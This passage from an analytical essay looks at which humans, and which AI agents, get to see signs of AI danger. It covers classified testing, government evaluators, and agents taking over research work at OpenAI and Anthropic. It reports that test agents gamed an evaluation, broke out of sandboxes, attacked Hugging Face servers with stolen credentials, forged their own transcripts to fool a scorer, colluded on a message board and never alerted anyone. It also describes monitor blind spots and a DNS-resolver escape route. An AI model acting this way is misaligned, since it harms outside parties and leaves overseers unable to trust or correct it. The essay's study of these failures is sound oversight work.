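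Outsiders also cannot see whether the nuclear experts agreed with one another. Chemistry experts disagreed about Mythos 5.1. Two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic published these ratings, so other chemists can ask what the third expert tried. The company can also choose to show outsiders more of its own confidential information than it publishes. Its 2026 policy provides for regular risk reports, published with some redactions, which it aims to have independent experts review. But Anthropic has no power to show those reviewers what the NNSA found.

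Suppose a tester believed that a model on public sale could give real help to someone building a nuclear bomb, and that nobody was fixing it. The tester could use the lawful reporting routes, within the limits that Stellar Wind exposed, but would commit a crime by issuing a public warning that gave away secrets. This restriction is easier to defend here than it was for the surveillance programme, because a detailed warning would reveal which model to ask and what to ask it. A delay in fixing the model is also less likely to be disastrous, because anyone building a bomb would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which no chatbot can supply.

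None of this explains why the public has no summary at all. The NNSA could have released one sentence on whether each version of Claude gave a novice meaningful help, perhaps after Anthropic had fixed any problem. Officials would worry that even a bare verdict helps an adversary choose a model, but they wrote a list of warning signs that uncleared engineers could use, which was surely harder. They wrote the list because Anthropic needed it to build something, and nobody needed a public summary in the same way.

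### What other government testers publish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the US government's main tester of commercial models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. On 5 May NIST (2026) announced new agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

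Like the NNSA, CAISI brings in witnesses who have knowledge that a company lacks, and it draws them from more fields. The public sees only part of what they find. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek. CAISI does not appear to have published a list of all its tests, so many results have presumably gone only to the developer and other agencies. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products, and the government's understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, but it does not list warning the public as a purpose. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that give it access, though it does not need a developer's goodwill to test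 a Chinese model that anyone can download.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has published a good deal about its tests but does not always name the models. In May 2024 it reported results for several leading models, identified only by colours. The public could learn that models of that generation had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not which developer's model had done best. The public learns of some of the institute's work only through a mention by the developer. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on analyses by the British and American institutes, which it did not publish.

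By September 2026 Anthropic was using its own panel of chemical-defence experts and publishing their ratings. A company would need the government's consent to make that change for nuclear weapons, because they fall under the born-secret rule, which has no equivalent in chemistry.

Neither government appears to publish how many tests it has classified. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of results the public, the developers and the agencies each receive, or whether the worst results are the ones kept secret.

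### Models on classified networks

Governments also use these models for everyday work, which produces far more transcripts than testing does. Anthropic began working with classified systems early because of Amazon, which had been building secure computing for US intelligence agencies since a 2013 partnership and later invested billions in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a platform for information classified up to "secret", run by the data-analysis contractor Palantir. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, this made Claude the first large language model used inside classified systems. By early 2026 Claude was deeply embedded in the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

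The dispute that led to Trump's order was over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The two sides also disagreed about whether the military would have had to call the company before using Claude against an incoming missile.

Anthropic could write such limits into a contract but had little ability to check whether anyone followed them. In a declaration filed in March 2026, during the company's lawsuit against the government, an Anthropic executive said that once Claude runs on an isolated classified system operated by a contractor, the company cannot see what users type and cannot switch the model off. The executive had reason to stress this because the Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might interfere with military operations. Still,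 the declaration is the most direct public evidence of how little a developer may see.

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. In a statement quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad*, it said that it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and have "cleared OpenAI personnel" in the loop. This should produce at least a few witnesses who understand the model. The statement does not specify how many there are or whether they read transcripts or only approve changes. They cannot freely discuss what they see with uncleared colleagues, who probably include most of the company's safety researchers.

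A developer that cannot see classified use may miss rare misbehaviour there. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found a few cases, fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, in which the model worked around safety controls or launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. A government office that collected 5,000 responses at that rate would have less than a 40% chance of getting even one such case, and staff who saw one might mistake it for an ordinary software fault. The developer can recognise a pattern because it collects records from many users. It can share what it learns with the government, which cannot easily send its own cases back.

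Even a transcript with no secrets in it may be hard to release. *Getting Started With Classified*, from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the NNSA's nuclear laboratories, requires staff to mark anything processed on a classified computer at the highest level they believe it contains. If they are unsure, they must mark it at the highest level the computer is approved for until an authorised reviewer has examined it. Under such a rule, a long record of an agent disabling a permission check could start out classified because nobody was certain what else it contained. An engineer who wanted the developer's opinion would first have to persuade a reviewer to examine it. More records could fall under rules like these as the government's secure systems grow. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, set up with Amazon, for information up to Secret/Restricted Data.

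Some agencies kept using Anthropic's models after Trump's order, which allowed six months to phase them out. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 only in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). There is no public information about what the agency had used the model for or whether anyone at Anthropic knew.

Secrecy can also keep a developer from learning about a danger that the government believes it has found. PBS reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models over what the company called unspecified national security concerns. If officials had found a real fault, by the company's account they had not told the engineers best placed to fix it what it was. Hardly anyone outside the government could challenge the officials' evidence if it was weak.

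## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and the AI agents that took part

The agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own systems and wrote out their reasoning as they went, but nobody read it until the attack was over. No classification rule or access list hid the attack from OpenAI. More than a thousand agents could see what was happening, so the episode is some evidence about whether AI agents can serve as witnesses when they do work that people would otherwise do.

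### How isolated agents came to work together

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. To measure its models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

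Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for one another in a service meant for downloading software. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent took over as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they put most of their effort into fooling it. They seem to have been mistaken, since OpenAI had not set up such a check. This effort led to the attack, because agents hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 of them joined in. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories,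 using flaws in the company's software and login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. A system that uses language models to sort through security alerts flagged it, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company had shut the agents out on 13 July, but when it published the disclosure it did not know whose models they were.

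OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about a different problem. Agents had broken into part of the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

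It took evidence from both companies to make the connection, and Hugging Face had published its evidence before it knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, during training. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responding staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software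 service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running the next day.

The leaders in charge of responding to incidents did not learn of the message board, or did not grasp its significance, until after the attack. OpenAI does not say whom the team in May told. People had witnessed the problem, or came close to it, but no effective warning reached those who could have kept the tests switched off. Different teams saw different pieces of the evidence at different times, and the responders in June, who had the most complete picture, judged it tolerable. No need-to-know rule seems to have caused the failure.

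The agents' chains of thought would have shown much more clearly what was happening. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but used them mainly on the coding agents its staff used, not on research runs like this one. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the test. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, though it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident one has already studied. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which would make the advice given on 27 June harder to justify.

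### What the agents wrote about the attack

METR could not count how many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. It checked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, during its first visit. In those transcripts, agents often wrote that their own or other agents' actions were not what the task intended, and METR found no agent that concluded they were allowed. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

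A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A second avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers for ethical reasons, but kept using stolen credentials. A third had gained access to someone's email account and asked on the message board whether it could write to a researcher to request data. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent dropped it.

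METR searched much more thoroughly for agents that thought of telling a person. It had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts piece by piece and list any passage in which an agent considered alerting people or tried to. The model explained each passage and scored its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then examined the highest-scoring passages and a random sample of the others. The search produced ten hits. METR judged that three to six of them were real, and the agents in those passages did not go on to contact anyone.

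According to METR's analysis software, some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others reasoned that they had no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. None of them looked for a way. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, including an agent that called for urgent containment after it found a private key in some logs.

The lack of an official channel probably explains part of the silence. An employee who found something similar would at least know a colleague to tell. But these agents had got onto the internet despite considerable obstacles, and at least one could send email, so a determined agent could probably have reached OpenAI.

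Many of these agents met the definition of a witness, except that they weren't people. They had seen the danger sign and, judging from the small sample, often knew what it was. Fear for themselves doesn't seem to have kept them quiet either. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn from the result, which is roughly the kind of sacrifice a human whistleblower makes for the public.

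### Three outsiders and 1,300 transcripts

Greenblatt and the two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI, and their work there shows how well people can reconstruct a danger afterwards from what agents leave behind. On their first visit, at the end of July, they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and later got about 200 more. They warned in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

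On their second visit, the investigators discovered how incomplete their transcripts were when they tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the investigators' transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had accessed the message board and supplied around 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. With these, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent.

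They discovered only on this third visit, in mid-August, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record showed a different command from the one that ran, or showed fake output. Agents had developed the technique to deceive the scorer they imagined, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

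OpenAI says that none of the record tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI counts a log as intact when it accurately records a false output. Neither organisation explains the difference. Either way, a transcript is weaker evidence than it looks if the agent can change what its tools report. The agents' chains of thought seem to have been more reliable, since METR searched for agents planning to falsify their reasoning and found none.

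Nobody could have read all of the transcripts unaided. Many ran to millions of tokens, the units of text that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. Even at a million tokens apiece, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check properly. One of the researchers jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

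GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that, as an analyst, it made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out lies and doubted that it would have noticed them.

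OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could examine and publish. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. They could publish only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and had to paraphrase the rest. They could not question the internal research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. METR acknowledged that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced its judgement while drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

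Still, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they said the data was incomplete, let nine of its researchers talk to them, and published its own report the same day. Without that cooperation, the investigators would have had only the first, unrepresentative set of transcripts. But the cooperation was voluntary, and within weeks OpenAI fired the employee who was METR's technical contact.

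### Why 700 agents are not 700 independent consciences

At the 0.5% reporting rate assumed earlier for people, the chance that at least one of the 700 agents that joined the attack would report it would have been 97%, if each had decided independently. For all 1,200 agents on the message board, it would have been 99.8%. No agent reported the attack, and less than 0.5% of the transcripts showed an agent even considering it.

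Nearly all the agents were copies of one model and shared everything it had learned in training, so they were not independent. METR estimates that about 95% ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It had also sometimes mistakenly rewarded the model for getting round a restriction to finish a task, and this kind of behaviour had become more common over at least one of the model's training runs.

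Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company's training produces a model inclined to report a danger like this one. If every copy of the model acts alike, the chance of a report is 5% whether the company runs one copy or 700. If 700 people each had a 5% chance of reporting the danger and decided independently, at least one report would be virtually certain.

A few agents either refused to take part or limited what they would do, evidently because of chance differences in their tasks and reasoning. But the message board made the agents' behaviour more alike. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Each newcomer found a large group already at work, with conventions and assignments, and agents treated the group's approval as a kind of authorisation. People do this too, but they also regularly spend time with others outside the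 group.

The same uniformity could be useful, because one successful change in training would make every copy more conscientious, whereas changing one of a company's 700 employees wouldn't change the rest. If the chance in the example rose from 5% to 90%, the chance of a report would also rise to 90%. It would be hard to know whether the change had worked, because a model may behave better in a test than in a long, frustrating task with nobody watching.

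### Tests in which models reported wrongdoing

In tests, AI models have reported wrongdoing. The best-known cases are in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers invented situations in which the model's users were doing something seriously wrong, let it operate a computer, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. Claude often took drastic action, including locking users out of their systems and sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one example, while working for a fictional drug company, it found falsified safety data from a trial and emailed regulators.

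Anthropic noted that earlier models had sometimes made such reports too, though less readily. It thought this reporting might be right in principle but could go wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information, and it advised customers to be careful with instructions of that kind.

Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (November 2025). They staged a range of misconduct cases and counted how often models reported the misconduct to an outside party without being asked. The rate varied widely between model families and rose substantially when the instructions urged the model to act morally. It fell when the assigned task was more complex, and when the model had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, which gave it other obvious things to do.

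Most of these conditions would have discouraged reporting in July. The tasks were extremely demanding, and the agents had plenty of other things to try. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, but METR describes instructions about which flaw the agents should use and mentions none about watching for misconduct. The agents' own involvement may matter more. In the tests the model was a bystander to a person's wrongdoing, but in July the wrongdoers were the agent's peers and usually the agent itself, so a report would also have been a confession that it was cheating. Good results in those tests are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would report in a situation like July's.

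Developers have mostly told their models not to contact outsiders. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepted that a model might in principle be right to report severe human misconduct externally after exhausting other options. But it wanted Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting for now, because Claude's judgement was not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society had no arrangements for handling such reports. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt on its own.

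In the same constitution, Anthropic asked Claude to report any rogue behaviour it knew of, whether its own or another AI's, to the people it answers to, even if they had not asked. An agent that followed this instruction would have told them about the message board.

### Whether a model should be able to alert outsiders

The case for allowing it is strongest when no human witnesses remain. In Forethought's example, a chief executive uses obedient AI systems to build hidden loyalties into the next model. Those systems might be the only ones able to report it. An internal report would go to the person responsible, much as a complaint about Stellar Wind would have gone through the official who ran it. A model also has no career to lose, and it can read every file it has access to.

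The most obvious objection is that models make mistakes. If a model carried out ten million tasks a day and wrongly flagged a serious crime in one of every 100,000, it would make 100 false accusations a day. An employee who suspects fraud can ask around for a month before reporting it, but a model often has only the documents in front of it. Someone could plant documents to make it accuse a rival. It may also be unable to tell a real crime from a test. METR's analysts were copies of a leading model, and they got a good deal wrong despite having detailed instructions.

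Confidentiality is another problem, because a hospital or an intelligence agency would be reluctant to give its records to a model that might email them to a regulator. If it kept the model out, the model could not report anything that happened there.

I expect safety staff to object most strongly that a model is harder to contain if it is allowed to contact outsiders whenever it judges this necessary.

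The July agents got onto the internet to cheat. If a monitor had detected one of them sending files to a stranger, it could not easily have determined whether the agent was sending a warning or stealing the files. A model that learns to override its operators for good reasons may also do so for bad ones.

These objections are much weaker against a channel for agents to alert people inside the company. A false alarm would take up only a few minutes of someone's time, although with enough of them people would miss the real ones. No confidential data would have to leave the company. Such a channel might also make agents less willing to conspire. METR found an agent that considered keeping a method off the message board, possibly because it expected another agent to use the method and then alert people. OpenAI's plan of action after the attack includes more monitors and clearer rules for employees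 who notice misbehaviour, but it does not mention any way for an agent to raise an alarm itself.

Models were better at catching problems in this episode when someone had assigned them to look. Language models helped Hugging Face spot the intrusion. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack and told nobody, but when METR asked the model to search, it found many examples of agents trying to tamper with their transcripts. This suggests assigning some models to watch and report, rather than relying on the models doing the work to interrupt it. But a monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same things they do, and a person still has to read its reports.

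## How much of AI research people still see at OpenAI and Anthropic

The agents in the July attack were taking a test, but OpenAI and Anthropic also use agents to build their next models. When an agent writes a program or runs an experiment in place of a researcher, it is possible that no person has seen the work.

### How much work has passed to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company studies the tasks its researchers hand to coding agents, which write and run software. An AI classifier checks the sessions for whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. OpenAI leaves out cases with no clear outcome and groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person.

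OpenAI updated the figures in a second *Research acceleration* report in November. In October, agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated between those months, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

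Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which produces the software that runs a finished model.

Until June 2026, people in OpenAI's research organisation worked more hours than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. In October, they ran for an average of 5.7 workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone who watched all day could not follow that much work as it happened, though reading it afterwards may be quicker.

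Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude had written over 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

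The amount of code has also grown quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the same filing, engineers contributed more than 45 times the 2024 average. The two figures may count different things, and Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code overstate productivity. But the figures are a fair guide to how much code there is to read.

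By a broader company measure, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI says that people still choose its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and high-level planning accounts for very little of what its agents write. In the six months before the company's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention gave someone a chance to see what the agent was doing, and there will be fewer of these chances as agents become more reliable.

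The number of people who see the research may also fall. OpenAI asked 101 staff what share of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. The question was hypothetical, but a company that made this trade would have fewer staff who could notice and report dangers.

### How little outsiders can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually broad access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but the study was not a controlled experiment.

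Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping rival developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe it in general terms. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. More readers would help with interpreting such evidence, but few people can see it.

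METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. The public knows about the disagreement but can't see all the data behind it.

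In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how well people can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. It also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

### Who reads the code

Code review is how engineers usually learn about work they did not do. A second person reads each change before it becomes part of the product and can ask why it was made.

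At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which skilled engineers had missed. People still review code too, but Anthropic says they have become a bottleneck.

Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and nobody on the team that makes it keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. An engineer who approved the final version in the morning would probably not have read the earlier versions or the reasons for rejecting them.

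Even before AI wrote code, one engineer rarely understood the whole of a large program, but somebody generally understood each part because they had written it. If Claude writes a part and another copy of Claude reviews it, there may be nobody who understands that part.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many have started building tools to show them what their agents are doing. This is sensible, but what they see then depends on what the tools select.

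### How people lose sight of the work

OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes during training about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. A training run can therefore produce warning signs long before anyone tests the finished model, and monitoring training runs is one of the jobs agents do best.

A person watching a run may notice something strange that has nothing to do with why they were looking. An agent may notice it too, but the agents in July mostly treated reporting as outside their task. If a researcher asks an agent whether a run is healthy and the agent says yes, the researcher has no particular reason to open the logs.

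AI agents are also doing safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents an open question about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

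This is good news for model safety and a strong reason not to keep agents out of safety work. But a researcher who spends a week on such a problem also sees much of how the models behave, including things nobody set out to measure. If agents do the work instead, people may get the method and the score without that experience.

In such cases, people usually see the agent's own account of its work, which can be wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the July transcripts for METR, some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report also criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. A company can check an agent's account by repeating the experiment or going back to the data, but this uses up some of the time the agent saved.

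Errors can also get through when the full work is public. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In mathematics a reader can check each step of a proof, and a computer can check a formal version. An agent's account of why a model behaved oddly in training is much harder to check.

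AI also produces some of the figures that describe its own work. OpenAI uses a classifier to judge success, and Anthropic's measure of coding sessions uses a copy of Claude. A systematic mistake by either judge would affect the figures managers use to decide how closely to supervise the agents. Both companies disclose that AI does the judging, and people could not read all the sessions themselves.

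People also become less able to report dangers when they approve work they can't follow. An Anthropic employee, whom the company quotes anonymously, said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This employee had access to everything and was responsible for the work, but had still lost track of it. The quote is one person's remark, which Anthropic chose for a frank description of the change.

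An outsider who counts the people with access to an AI agent's transcripts could overestimate how many would see a sign of danger. If a company gives 200 people access but they all read only the agent's closing summary, none of them will see a danger sign that the summary leaves out.

### Learning what normal looks like

Recognising a danger sign depends on experience. An engineer who has watched a hundred training runs can tell that the next one is odd.

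Several changes at the two companies could make such experience rarer. OpenAI's teams have held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts have also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Agents now answer many of these questions, and OpenAI does not think the questions have moved to another channel run by people.

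This is clearly better for the researcher with a broken experiment. But the people who ran those office hours saw faults from many projects, and were well placed to notice when three teams had the same strange problem. Such conversations are becoming rarer because researchers no longer need them, not because a need-to-know rule forbids them.

In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews. Some engineers worried about losing their skills, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. Anthropic reported that some also said they worked less with colleagues as they worked more with AI. These are the engineers' own impressions, since the survey did not test their skills.

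Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs now make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. Senior staff may be better at recognising dangers today, but they learned this largely by doing work that AI agents have taken over, and it isn't clear where their successors will learn it.

### The case for monitors

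Automation also makes some oversight easier, because an agent leaves a transcript that a monitor can read in full at any hour. Nobody ever kept a full record of what human researchers tried and thought, and colleagues saw only what the researchers chose to show them.

OpenAI has extended its monitoring to more of its research work since the July attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the stricter isolation introduced alongside this monitoring.

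If a danger shows up within a single transcript, a monitor like this is more likely to find it than a person who opens one transcript in a thousand. A monitor can also search for patterns across teams, which few employees can do. For days in July, the agents stated their intentions openly in transcripts that nobody was reading, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A working monitor would probably have helped more than giving more staff permission to read those transcripts.

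But somebody still has to read the transcripts that a monitor flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day and a monitor flags 1% of them, or 100. If ten people read five each a day, half of the flagged transcripts go unread.

Suppose also that ten of the 10,000 contain a real danger sign and the monitor flags eight of those. If the readers choose at random, they will see four on average. Nobody sees the other six, because the monitor missed two and four are in the unread half. Only one person reads each of the four, and that person may be tired or may never have seen anything like it.

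The company could hire more readers, but the work may grow faster than the team. OpenAI's agent runtime per researcher rose elevenfold. If the number of transcripts in the example also rose elevenfold and the ten readers kept the same pace, they would read fewer than one in twenty flagged transcripts.

Ranking the flags would help, because people could start with the most serious. But they would then depend on the monitor's ranking as well as its flags, and would rarely see the low-ranked cases that might reveal mistakes in the ranking. Also reading a random sample of low-ranked flags, as METR did with the July transcripts, would partly solve this with little extra work.

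### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The steps included escaping from sandboxes, creating message boards and trying to get around monitors.

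The figure includes failed attempts and incidents from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. In one test, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but it could not solve the test's tasks any other way. The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces many incidents.

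The large number of incidents under investigation is partly a success for monitoring, since a company that did not look would have found nothing to investigate. Investigators may still not have time to understand them. If there were 30,000 incidents and each took 20 minutes to assess, five people could do the work in about a year, and either company could easily afford to employ them. But if the transcripts were as long as many of those from July, one person would need centuries to read all 30,000 in full, so people can either check every incident briefly or study a few thoroughly.

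Relying on monitors also changes who witnesses problems. Any engineer in the company could stumble on something odd, but monitors' flags usually go to a small team that managers have chosen. That team is in effect a short access list and has the same weaknesses.

The team's job is to report its findings to managers, so its members are much more likely than ordinary employees to raise an internal warning. If the managers do nothing, only a handful of people know enough to take the matter further.

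### The incident of 20 September 2026

OpenAI's new controls failed about a month after it announced them. On 20 September, an agent was taking an information-search test without internet access when it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent used this service to send questions to a public chatbot.

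A resolver passes requests to look up names to computers outside the network, so an agent can hide a message in the name it asks about and receive an answer the same way. This is easy to overlook because a resolver seems only to look up names. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network restrictions.

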